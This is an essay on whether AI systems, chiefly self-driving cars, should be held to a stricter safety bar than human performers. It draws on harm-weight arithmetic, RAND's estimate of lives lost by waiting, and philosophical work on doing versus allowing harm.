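# Is a stricter safety bar for AI than for humans morally justified?

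## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI systems have begun to take over tasks in which a mistake can injure or kill someone. Self-driving cars carry passengers on city streets, and medical software reads scans and suggests diagnoses. Before such a system replaces people, somebody has to decide how safe it must be. Many people want it to be much safer than the humans it replaces, and philosophers and safety engineers disagree about whether that demand is morally justified.

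Suppose human drivers in a region kill 100 people a year, and a company offers a fleet of self-driving cars that would do the same driving and kill 60. Most of the 60 would be different people, because the cars would make different mistakes. They would not crash from drunkenness or fatigue, but they may misread a scene that any human driver would understand. If 10 of the 60 would have died anyway, the switch saves 90 people and kills 50 who would otherwise have lived.

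In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars Are Far Murkier* (2013), the philosopher Patrick Lin described the same trade-off with American figures. About 32,000 people a year were dying on US roads, and self-driving cars might halve that total by saving 20,000 people while causing 4,000 new deaths. Lin then imagined cars that saved all 32,000 but killed 31,000 others. This would still save a net 1,000 lives, but he doubted that people would be quick to accept it. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith had put a similar dilemma to audiences and found them largely unconcerned as long as more people were saved than killed.

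### The bar and the benchmark

A *safety bar* is the highest rate of error or harm at which a system may do a task. The *human benchmark* is the human performance used for comparison, such as that of the average driver or of a careful and competent one. A *stricter bar* requires the AI system to do better than the human benchmark. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year and a self-driving fleet that replaced them would kill 60. The fleet would get a permit if the bar were set at the human benchmark, but not if it were set at 50 deaths. In that case, human drivers would go on killing 100 people a year until a system met the stricter bar.

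Some safety bars in use are set at the human benchmark or just above it. "Positive risk balance", as *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines it, requires a lower risk of injury and death than that of a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. According to Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to Australian regulators, selling driverless cars is unethical unless they are safer than human drivers. The submission sets no further margin. United Nations and European Union rules also use human driving as their baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

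The human benchmark is hard to define. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a new automated car that drives in fair weather on empty city streets. Its makers compare it with an average for human drivers that includes snow, drunk driving, and cars that are 12 years old on average. In Pennsylvania, the most dangerous type of road has about five times the death rate per mile of the safest, so changing the benchmark can move the bar as much as requiring the machine to be "five times as safe". Koopman and Widen also describe what they call a risk subsidy, in which a new car's automatic emergency braking prevents so many crashes that the car is safer than the average vehicle on the road, even though its computer drives worse than a person would in that same car.

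Some demands that sound like a stricter bar for AI are disputes over which human driver to compare it with. Nees found in 2019 that most people rate their own driving as above average, and *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) uses this result to explain why "safer than the average driver" persuades so few people. Someone who wants a self-driving car to drive as well as she thinks she does is, in her own view, asking only for parity with herself.

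### Doing harm and allowing it

To *do harm* is to bring it about, while to *allow harm* is to fail to prevent harm that comes from elsewhere. Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State* gives an example of each. In the first, I hit your toe with a mallet. In the second, I stand next to you while a heavy jar lands on your toe, though I could have deflected it. Your toe may hurt just as much in both cases, but most people would judge me more harshly for hitting it.

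Two rules of common-sense morality rest on this difference. The *constraint against doing harm* forbids harming someone even to prevent somewhat greater harm to others. In a case that Hosein discusses, a driver hurrying to the shore to save five people from drowning may not run over a person lying in the road with a broken leg. The *permission to allow harm* lets people decline to prevent a harm when preventing it would require too great a sacrifice from them. For example, a healthy person may keep both kidneys even if a stranger will die without one. Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that people's bodies can belong to them only if both rules hold. This is one of several theories of why doing harm is worse than allowing it. Woollard treats neither rule as absolute.

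*Consequentialism* is the view that the right choice is the one with the best expected results, however they come about. A town council with money to rebuild one road junction reasons this way when it picks the one where the work will prevent the most injuries. Consequentialists apply this method to every choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains that they think doing harm is no worse than merely allowing it, and that their opponents almost universally disagree. If deaths are the only results at stake, the fleet is an easy case for a consequentialist, because its *net risk*, the total expected harm with the system minus the total without it, is 60 − 100 = −40, or 40 fewer deaths a year.

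### The harm weight

Anyone who thinks the 60 deaths count for more than their number should be able to say how much more. The *harm weight*, written *w*, is the number of deaths caused by humans that one death caused by the AI system counts as equal to. Let *h* be the rate at which human performers cause harm and *a* the rate at which the AI system would. Replacing them is acceptable when

w × a < h

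Dividing both sides by *w* gives a < h / w, so the system must be more than *w* times as safe as the humans. It has to remove more than 1 − 1/w of the harm.

| Harm weight *w* | Reduction in harm required | Deaths must stay below (humans cause 100) | Fleet that kills 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | about 9% | 91 | accept |
| 2 | 50% | 50 | reject |
| 4 | 75% | 25 | reject |
| 10 | 90% | 10 | reject |

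Someone who trusts the figures but still rejects the fleet because machine-caused deaths are worse must think that one such death is at least as bad as 100/60, or about 1.67, deaths caused by drivers.

Lin considered a similar test, which requires the lives saved to be at least two, three or four times the lives lost. The two tests can give different results because Lin's leaves out the people who would die either way. In the example, 90 people are saved and 50 lost, a ratio of 1.8. With 20,000 saved and 4,000 lost, the ratio is 5, although total deaths have only halved. Lin objected that any such line is arbitrary "without a guiding principle", and the objection applies equally to *w*. Matching a gut reaction doesn't justify a number, so a defender of a stricter bar needs to explain why *w* should exceed 1 and roughly by how much.

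Weights above 1 are at least familiar outside road safety. The jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Hosein suggests that this ratio may reflect the idea that the state should weigh the harm it inflicts more heavily than the crimes it fails to prevent, but grants that the ratio can be defended in other ways.

The weight may also rise for bad reasons. The University of Oxford's *Autonomous Vehicles* points out that the people who die are visible, while the people a safety measure saves are statistics. Nobody knows, for example, that they would have caught polio without the vaccine. The same page notes that a British learner driver's eyesight test is to read a number plate from a set distance, usually while standing on the pavement, and that there would be an outcry if a self-driving car had to pass nothing harder.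 It suggests this is partly because people want to go on driving, and so go easy on human drivers. That would explain a double standard without justifying it. Experiments and surveys can measure the weight people actually use, but the case for a stricter bar depends on whether their reasons for it are good.

### A margin for doubt

A stricter bar can rest on an evidential reason or a moral one. The evidential reason is that a margin guards against overestimating the system's safety. The figure of 60 was given as a known fact, but a real regulator gets a forecast. Someone with a harm weight of exactly 1 might still refuse a system with a forecast of 95 deaths, for fear that the true number is 130. The moral reason is that harm from an AI system counts for more, even when everyone knows exactly how much of it there will be.

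Koopman and Widen give reasons to distrust early forecasts of how safe self-driving cars will be. Fatal crashes are so rare that a new fleet cannot have driven far enough for anyone to know how often it causes them. Every car in the fleet also runs the same software, so a faulty update or a power cut that knocks out traffic lights could cause many severe crashes at once, which human drivers are unlikely to do.

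But uncertainty alone does not justify a margin. The true number might also be 60, in which case refusing the system would mean 40 more deaths a year. If *w* is 1 and the forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, by similar amounts, a system with a forecast of 95 deaths is still the better choice. A margin is justified only if there is reason to think that forecasts tend to be too low, or that wrongly admitting a system does more damage than wrongly keeping it out. It is plausible that a forecast is too low when it comes from a company that profits from approval and has tested its cars in mild conditions.

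A single safety threshold can reflect both moral reasons and uncertainty about the forecast. Suppose a regulator sets *w* at 2 and also fears that the true harm could be one and a half times the forecast. The forecast then has to stay below 100 / (2 × 1.5), or about 33 deaths, and an outsider who sees only the 33 cannot tell how much of it comes from ethics and how much from caution. We can separate the two by asking how many deaths the regulator would accept with perfect information. If the regulator would accept 99, the stricter bar was only a precaution and ought to be relaxed as the fleet builds up a record. If the regulator would still require fewer than 50, the stricter bar rests partly on a moral view, which the regulator has to defend.

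### Who is choosing

The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives no reason to call a crash with a self-driving car worse than a crash with a human driver, because the car and the human driver both do harm. The most obvious moral argument for a harm weight above 1 therefore fails as it stands, since it relies on doing harm being worse than allowing it. A person who drives into someone without noticing, and so causes her death, has "undoubtedly killed her", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Woollard goes further and counts a driver as doing harm even if the car skids towards a pedestrian and the driver, too frightened to swerve, makes no movement, since we treat the car as an extension of the driver's body.

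It matters only from the standpoint of someone deciding whether to build, permit or use the system. That person compares the deaths that would follow from going ahead with those from holding back, and may have a different relation to each.

| Who decides | Deaths if the system goes ahead | Deaths if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Caused by its own product: the nearest thing to doing harm | Caused by human drivers: the maker allows them |
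| Regulator | Caused by cars it permitted: doing, enabling or allowing, depending on the theory | Caused by drivers it licensed: usually classed as allowing |
| User who would otherwise drive | Caused by a car the user chose to ride in: possibly doing | Caused by the user at the wheel: doing |

The contrast is sharpest for the maker, but even there Woollard thinks society has not yet decided when a designer counts as doing what the car does.

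It is much less clear whether the regulator does harm or merely allows it. Granting a permit removes a barrier, and philosophers disagree about how to class that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Philippa Foot counted removing a barrier as a way of allowing harm, while Barry and Øverland put it in a category of its own, worse than allowing harm and less bad than doing it. *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, by Sunstein and Vermeule, rejects the distinction between acts and omissions for governments as misleading, because government is "a special kind of moral agent". Hosein defends a version of the distinction for the state and argues that an official who kills someone treats that person worse than one who fails to protect them. But Hosein also holds that the state does not authorise an action merely by failing to prohibit it, and that other people's choices further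 down the causal chain limit its complicity. On that view, a regulator who lets the fleet onto the road has probably not killed the 60, so the constraint gives little reason to refuse the permit. The regulator also issues driving licences, so it has permitted the driving that leads to the 100 deaths too.

A user who would otherwise drive is not choosing between doing harm and allowing it. She risks doing harm herself when she drives, and if riding in a self-driving car also counts as doing harm, she should choose the smaller risk. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) concludes that once self-driving cars are safer, on sale and comparable in price, driving oneself will become morally impermissible, at least after a certain period.

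The constraint against doing harm may not apply even to the maker. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, explores the view that the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it when the behaviour raises nobody's risk in advance. If the fleet makes every road user safer, then the 50 new victims also had a lower chance of dying at the start of the year. Lin offers a similar defence, that luck determines who is harmed in accidents and nobody has a right to be spared bad luck. Unruh's condition is hard to meet, however, because a lower total number of deaths does not guarantee a lower risk for each person. Koopman and Widen cite the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a self-driving car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, but pedestrians as a group face greater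 danger, so the constraint still applies to harming them.

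## RAND's estimate of the deaths caused by waiting for safer cars

While regulators wait for self-driving cars to meet a stricter safety bar, human drivers go on killing people. This is consequentialists' main objection to stricter bars. In 2017 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, tried to estimate how many deaths the wait would cause. Its report, *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares three policies for the United States, which would let people buy self-driving cars once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

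Kalra and Groves compared the policies in 500 hypothetical futures. In the long term, waiting never saved more lives than the permissive policy. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting. In the short term, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the benefit of early release at thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, though a passage it quotes from the report mentions hundreds of thousands for the short term.

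### How the model adds up deaths

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates how many lives self-driving cars would save under assumptions that users choose. Users set how fast driving would grow without self-driving cars and how much safer ordinary cars will become. They also set when self-driving cars arrive, how widely they spread, how much extra travel they cause, how safe they are at first and later, and whether cars already on the road can receive later improvements. The model then calculates each year's road deaths with and without self-driving cars and adds up the differences to get the number of lives saved.

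RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the futures RAND modeled. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, and after 40 years they cover 80% of all miles. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, the rules keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then adopt them faster, and the cars cover 80% of all miles after 30 years. By 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

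A rough version of the sum shows where the gap comes from. In any one year,

lives saved = D × s × r

where *D* is the number of people who would die if humans did all the driving, *s* is the share of miles that self-driving cars cover, and *r* is the reduction in the death rate on those miles. Suppose *D* stays at 36,640, the latest official US estimate for a full year, and *s* and *r* rise in straight lines between RAND's dates. Early release then saves about 770,000 lives by 2070, and late release about 396,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND's future also has Americans driving more, but the ratio between them is almost the same.

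Only about 52,000 of those 770,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. About 70% of the gap between the two policies arises after 2040, when the cars are equally safe under both but early release has produced a larger fleet. RAND's result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that people take decades to switch and start switching only when the cars go on sale.

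The same arithmetic explains why the results are so similar across the 500 futures. A car that is safer than human drivers from its first day saves lives on every mile it takes over. Releasing it earlier can increase deaths only if that slows later adoption or improvement, or if people travel more because of it. The futures share this structure, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among 500 separate studies would be. The estimate also depends on somebody being able to tell a car that is 10% safer from one that is 10% more dangerous. Kalra and Groves admitted that there was no accepted method for doing this.

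RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a start-up developing self-driving vehicles, and said that he had no influence on the report.

### What a year's delay costs

The 36,640 deaths come from NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026), published by the US road safety agency. They are its estimate for 2025, and they amount to 1.10 deaths for every 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. Suppose self-driving cars were ready to take over a tenth of those miles at half the human death rate. Human drivers kill 3,664 people on that tenth, and the cars would kill 1,832. Keeping the cars off the road for a year would therefore cost 1,832 lives, or 5% of the national total:

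0.10 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.05

This is the loss from waiting if *w* is 1. If *w* is 2, the 1,832 deaths the cars would cause weigh as much as the 3,664 they would prevent, so releasing the cars and holding them back are equally good. If *w* is higher than 2, delaying for a year is better.

Giving the deaths that self-driving cars cause a weight of 2 has much less effect on RAND's long-run comparison. The next table repeats the rough sum for the two futures with different weights.

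| Harm weight *w* | Net lives saved by 2070: release in 2020, 10% safer | Net lives saved by 2070: release in 2040, 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 770,000 | 396,000 |
| 2 | 660,000 | 352,000 |
| 5 | 330,000 | 220,000 |
| 10 | −220,000 | 0 |

Waiting is better only when *w* is above about 6.7. The early cars are the most dangerous, but there are few of them, and the later cars that drive most of the miles are very safe.

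A regulator with a weight of 2 could therefore reach opposite verdicts depending on how far ahead she looks. In the early-release scenario, the cars do not become twice as safe as human drivers until the middle of 2027. Until then, they kill about 13,000 people on miles where human drivers would have killed about 20,600. She should refuse if she judges each of those years alone, but approve if she adds up all the years to 2070. To refuse anyway, she has to appeal to a constraint that nobody may harm the early victims for the sake of people who will travel more safely in the 2050s.

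Delay also causes fewer deaths if human driving becomes safer by other means. NHTSA counted 39,254 deaths in 2024, according to Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026). Deaths then fell by about 2,600 in a single year, more than the 1,832 in the worked example, while self-driving cars covered only a tiny fraction of the miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) shows a further fall of about 4.3% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with a year earlier.

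Extra travel could cancel the gain. The journalist David Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points out that pleasant self-driving trips will probably lead people to travel more, so deaths per mile could fall while deaths per person do not. RAND's model has an input for extra travel, and the 10% policy is especially sensitive to it, because passengers in cars that are 10% safer would have to travel only 11% more to cancel the benefit, compared with twice as far in cars that halve the death rate.

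### Whether cars can improve without wide release

Waiting did no harm only in futures where the cars improved quickly without wide release. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible. Self-driving software learns largely from experience on the road, and in 2017 developers had only small fleets with safety drivers.

Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, has since made its cars safer with a small fleet. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin reports that, by the company's own figures, its cars have driven more than 220 million miles with 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Americans drive about 15,000 times that distance in a year. In RAND's early-release scenario, the cars took 15 years on sale to the public to become 90% safer. If Waymo's figures hold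 up, its cars achieved a similar gain less than nine years after the RAND study.

This counts against RAND's premise, but Kalra and Groves were writing about cars that consumers could buy and use, and Waymo has had an easier job. As of January 2026, its cars had mostly driven on city streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, according to Zipper. The cars also made some of their mistakes on public roads. In April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into high water in San Antonio, and in June the company recalled its software after several cars entered stretches of highway closed for construction. Larger fleets will meet more such situations, as Kalra and Groves expected.

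Not every software change makes the cars safer, although the cars only get better in the two futures RAND illustrates. The engineer Philip Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because nobody knows in advance whether the new version is better.

Waymo's history suggests an option that RAND's three policies leave out. A regulator can admit a small fleet on easy roads, let it improve there, and widen the permit later. Delaying wide release sacrifices few lives while only a small fleet is ready, since a fleet that drove a thousandth of American miles at half the human death rate would save about 18 lives a year. But a slow start would still cause many deaths if it postponed the decades in which people replace their cars, because most of RAND's gap came from those decades. Robotaxis might speed up this transition, because passengers can switch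 without buying a car. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* cites predictions that most people will eventually pay for single rides and own fewer cars, but adds that rides may cost more than driving for some time.

### Whether early crashes could set adoption back

Early release could also lead to more deaths if it turned the public against the cars. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* describes how cars released as soon as they beat the average driver would still have many accidents, and how the news coverage could make people doubt that they are safe. Kalra told RAND that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt" and might cause the greatest loss of life of all.

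The model does not calculate this, because none of its listed inputs makes adoption depend on crashes. Users set the pace of adoption themselves, so they can enter a collapse by hand. But RAND's two totals can be used to work out how likely a backlash would have to be to justify waiting. Suppose early release carried some risk of ending adoption for good, with no lives saved, and late release carried none. Waiting until 2040 would save more lives on average only if that risk were above 47%, since 580,000 is 53% of 1.1 million. A shorter wait loses fewer lives, so a smaller risk could justify it.

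Kalra and Groves therefore did not recommend the 10% policy. Canadian Underwriter quotes them as writing that it may be "too permissive given social expectations" about machines, and that a middle ground might save the most lives overall. So a study that people cite against stricter bars supports a moderately strict one. The reason is entirely consequentialist. It gives no extra weight to a death caused by a machine, and it would no longer apply if the public stopped reacting so strongly.

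Events since 2017 give some idea of how large a backlash can be. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a self-driving car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran her over and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its permits, several of its leaders resigned, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. The backlash ended Cruise, and the cover-up had a lot to do with that, but Waymo, another self-driving car company, kept expanding in the same city.

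Slotkin gives an older case in which the public did set back a safety technology. In 1974 US regulators required a device that kept a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. It worked, but drivers found it patronising, and a heavy bag of groceries on the seat could trigger it. Congress outlawed it within a year. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin that the episode delayed car safety technology by years. The first airbags killed some people, most often children and small adults, in low-speed crashes, but regulators kept them and let manufacturers reduce their force.

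Slotkin's essay, from July 2026, also shows how the objection has changed since RAND made it. Kalra and Groves warned about a rule that might keep self-driving cars off the market. Slotkin worries more about public distrust, which slows adoption where the cars are already legal. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, stalled Waymos made the local news although nobody was hurt. On an average day, he writes, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and that day's deaths did not make the news. (NHTSA's estimate for 2025 works out at about 100 a day.) Slotkin calls this a double standard that "allows people to die", but he doesn't think better statistics will end it. He wants every operator to report its crashes per mile, with regulators checking the numbers, and companies to treat the feeling of safety as part of their job, as hospitals have learned to do.

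### What a regulator does by refusing

On one view, a regulator that turns down a fleet that would have saved 1,832 people has only allowed harm, because human drivers cause the deaths and the regulator leaves the roads as they were.

The other view starts from the fact that someone else was ready to prevent those deaths. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) describes a case in which a person jumps from a burning building. A firefighter sets up a net and hurries off to help others, and then the jumper's enemy takes the net away. The enemy did not start the fire, but McMahan counts this as killing because the enemy removed protection that somebody else had provided. When people stop giving aid that still depends on their own efforts, he thinks they only let the person die.

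A regulator who shuts down a safe fleet already running is much like the enemy with the net. One who refuses a first permit is more like a guard who keeps the firefighter from reaching the building. The cars belong to the company, so in both cases the regulator is blocking someone else's help, not withholding its own. This makes refusal look closer to doing harm than the first view allows.

The comparison leaves out the people the cars would kill. McMahan's net endangers nobody. If it were likely to crush passers-by, the guard would have a reason to stop the firefighter, because doing so would protect people from harm the firefighter was about to do. A regulator who refuses a permit blocks a rescue but also prevents some killings. Calling the refusal an act does not settle which of these matters more.

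It may be unclear whether a regulator has acted or failed to act. Two countries might keep the same fleet off the road in different ways. In one, every new vehicle needs approval, and the regulator doesn't approve the fleet. In the other, companies may sell any vehicle that isn't banned, and the regulator bans the fleet. The first regulator seems to have failed to act and the second to have acted, yet the same number of people die in both countries for the same reason. It would be odd if a difference in licensing law meant that only the second regulator had wronged them.

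Sunstein and Vermeule (2006) draw a general conclusion of this kind from a much more disturbing case, the death penalty. They assume that executions deter murder (one study they cite found 18 fewer murders for each execution) and ask why a state should then spare murderers and let a larger number of innocent people die. The usual answer is that the state kills when it executes murderers but only fails to prevent killing when it spares them. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that this distinction fails for governments, whatever it is worth between private persons. In their view, a government cannot excuse a policy that leads to more deaths by pointing out that others do the killing.

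Under the precautionary principle, governments often act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Sunstein and Vermeule think governments should take a policy that might save many lives just as seriously. A regulator who doubts the safety figures for self-driving cars would then be unable to treat refusing to allow them as the cautious choice. Sunstein and Vermeule add, however, that a government should not commit what many people see as a serious wrong on speculation alone.

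The evidence that executions deter murder is disputed, but the argument about governments can be assessed separately. One reply is that an execution is a deliberate killing, which makes it a different kind of wrong from deterring too few murders. This is a good reply about the death penalty, but it gives little support to a stricter safety bar, because a regulator does not intend anyone's death, whether they issue a permit or refuse one.

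Another reply, in *Killing in Good Conscience*, is that the same logic would justify other injustices by the state. This objection also applies to cars when a fleet saves lives overall but puts pedestrians in more danger, as in Noah Goodall's example, because a regulator who looked only at total deaths would approve it.

One can also object that if a government is fully responsible for every death it could prevent, it is as responsible for the deaths that a lower speed limit would prevent as for those that result from refusing a permit. Consequentialists can accept this and add that the burdens differ, since a lower limit slows everyone down, while granting a permit leaves people free to go on driving.

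Even if refusing a permit counts as allowing harm, a regulator may still need to justify the refusal. The permission to allow harm depends on the sacrifice needed to prevent it, and signing a permit requires none. The regulator therefore needs another reason not to prevent the deaths, such as the moral claims of the people the cars would kill or doubt about the safety figures.

### Whether human driving needs a defence

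Some philosophers think the comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers should apply to the drivers too. Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, who wrote the Monash University (2018) submission on when self-driving cars may be sold, argue that it should be illegal for people to drive once the cars are safer for third parties, because a human driver will then be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

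Sparrow and Howard argue that people may have a right to risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to risk other people's. The law does let drivers endanger others, and lower speed limits would reduce that danger. But public support for drink-driving laws shows that people resent risks that travel does not require. If self-driving cars would cause fewer deaths than human drivers at the same speeds, Sparrow and Howard see a strong case for moving to a fully self-driving fleet as soon as possible, even if the cars are not perfect.

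Vikram Bhargava and Brian Berkey develop the drink-driving comparison in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They argue that driving oneself is wrong when self-driving cars are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well, and put others at less risk. Their main premise is that if two ways of reaching the same end are equally available, effective and costly, a person must not choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others.

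Bhargava and Berkey defend this premise by asking what makes drunk driving wrong. A drunk driver puts others at more risk than a sober one and could easily avoid doing so, perhaps by waiting or finding another driver. Using a self-driving car would often be even easier. Some people would miss the pleasure of driving, but nobody accepts the pleasure of drinking as an excuse for driving drunk. Drinkers can still drink when they aren't going to drive, just as enthusiasts could still drive on private roads and racetracks.

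The duty depends on what each person would have to pay. Someone renting a car for a trip would have to choose a self-driving one if both kinds cost the same. Someone who already owns an ordinary car and cannot afford to replace it may keep driving it. For the same reason, Bhargava and Berkey reject an immediate ban on driving, though they would ban the production and sale of new ordinary cars once the four conditions hold. If self-driving cars still cost more, they suggest tax credits for buyers, a tax on ordinary cars, or a government buyback of old cars.

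They count even a 5% or 10% greater risk as significant when it falls on a large population. RAND's most permissive policy lets self-driving cars go on sale when they are 10% safer than human drivers, which makes human drivers about 11% more dangerous than the cars. By this standard, human driving would already be wrong at that point, provided the other conditions also held.

A stricter bar fits badly with this. Suppose a regulator demands that the cars be twice as safe as human drivers and rejects a fleet that is 40% safer as too dangerous. People then go on driving, which is more dangerous still. As long as she refuses the fleet, they have no safer way to travel by car, so Bhargava and Berkey's condition about availability fails and the drivers do nothing wrong by imposing the extra risk.

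She can answer that drivers and regulators face different choices. A driver chooses between two ways of endangering others and ought to take the less dangerous one, while a regulator decides whether to allow a new source of danger onto the roads. But this answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing harm, so it works only if that distinction applies to governments, which is open to doubt.

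The comparison with drunk driving is weaker for individual drivers than for the population. Alcohol makes nearly everyone drive worse, so the rule against drunk driving applies to good drivers too. But a car that is 10% safer than the average driver may be less safe than a careful one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. A careful driver who switched to such a car might put others at more risk. Under Bhargava and Berkey's premise, she should then keep driving herself, at least until the cars are safer than she is.

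She would have trouble knowing she was such a driver, since nearly all drivers believe they are better than average. A government cannot easily test each driver either, so it has to make rules for drivers in general. Slotkin expects the change to come with less compulsion, as people get used to the cars and insurance figures become less favorable to human drivers. He writes that driving will become a choice that "you'll have to explain".

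## A self-driving car on the way to hospital and the rule against doing harm

A self-driving car is taking a badly injured passenger to hospital down a very narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in its path. The car cannot swerve. If it stops, the passenger will die, and if it drives on, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard argues that the car must stop, just as a human driver would have to, and that an ethics that let it continue would be "utterly implausible".

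Woollard credits an earlier version of the case to the philosopher Frances Kamm in *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?*, a summary for general readers. Nyholm (2023) recounts in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* that Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance in 1996. Its programmers had to decide in advance whether it would always put speed first when a patient was dying, even if it hit pedestrians on the way, or never do so.

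One person dies whether or not Woollard's car stops, so counting deaths gives no reason to stop. A car that only minimised deaths could do either, and with two dying passengers it would have to drive on. Another philosopher, Warren Quinn, considered a train carrying a rescuer to five people who will otherwise die. A man is on the track ahead, and Quinn thought it wrong for the rescuer to let the train run him over, even to save the five. If Quinn and Woollard are right, a death that someone causes can count for more than one that someone fails to prevent. One might defend a harm weight above 1 on that basis.

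### Push and Non-Interpose

Woollard's main evidence is a pair of cases about people. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he reaches a hospital soon. In Push, a boulder blocks his road, and he can get past only by pushing it down a slope, where it would kill Victor, who is trapped there. In Non-Interpose, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor. Bob could stop it by driving his car into its path, but he would then get to the hospital too late.

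Most people think that Bob may drive on in Non-Interpose but may not push the boulder in Push. In both cases Victor dies the same death, and Bob would have to give up his own life to prevent it. But Bob kills Victor in Push and only lets him die in Non-Interpose. Some readers may feel that it is permissible to do anything to save one's own life. Woollard suggests that they reduce what Bob stands to lose until they find a loss that he may avoid by letting Victor die but not by killing him.

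### Why doing harm might be worse

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, distinguished negative duties, such as the duty not to kill or rob, from positive duties to give help. The driver of a runaway tram who can only choose between a track with five workmen and a track with one has two conflicting negative duties, and should do the least injury possible. A judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man, however, would be injuring one person to help others. Foot thought that negative duties are generally stricter, even when the duty to help is at its strongest, so parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

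This ranks the two kinds of duty without explaining the ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn explained it by arguing that people need a say over what happens to their own bodies. If others were allowed to kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, his body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that many other sets of rights would also give him some say, such as one that gave priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Quinn had shown that people need some special protection, but not why it should be specifically against being harmed by others.

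Samuel Scheffler based the rule against doing harm on the agent rather than the victim. He argued that people who hold themselves to any moral rule already see their own actions as their responsibility in a way that other events are not. If morality required only that they bring about the best result at every opportunity, their agency would be a mere instrument. He thought this would conflict with how we blame people, since whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming them would do any good.

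Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, tries to fill the gap in Quinn's argument by distinguishing two ways of imposing on a person. Someone's behaviour can intrude on what belongs to another, as when Bob's boulder crushes Victor. Someone's needs can also intrude, by requiring another person to put their body or property at that person's service. A laptop is hardly mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I must type up strangers' work whenever this would help them more than it would burden me. The constraint against doing harm protects people from the first kind of intrusion, and the permission to allow harm protects them from the second. Neither protection extends to the weather, since my body is no less mine if I get soaked in a rainstorm while you stand by with a spare umbrella.

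Quinn's explanation depends on facts about the victim, Scheffler's on facts about the agent, and Woollard's on both. This difference hardly matters for human drivers, because the driver and the victim are both people.

### A test for doing harm

Woollard's test for whether someone does harm, rather than merely allowing it, is whether an unbroken chain of "substantial" facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. Positive facts, which are facts that something is the case, are usually substantial. The fact that the boulder is rolling is substantial, but the fact that no wall stands in its way is normally just a background condition. In Push, Bob pushes the boulder, it rolls down the slope, and it hits Victor, so the chain is complete. In Non-Interpose, the only thing linking Bob to the death is that his car was not in the boulder's path, so he merely allows it.

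The test also depends on ownership. Suppose Bob drives away a parked car that is shielding Victor. Woollard thinks Bob only stops helping if he owns the car, but does harm if Victor owns it, because he has then taken away protection that belonged to Victor. This brings a partly moral idea into what looked like a plain description of events. Woollard accepts that, since on her account the distinction was always about intruding on what belongs to someone else.

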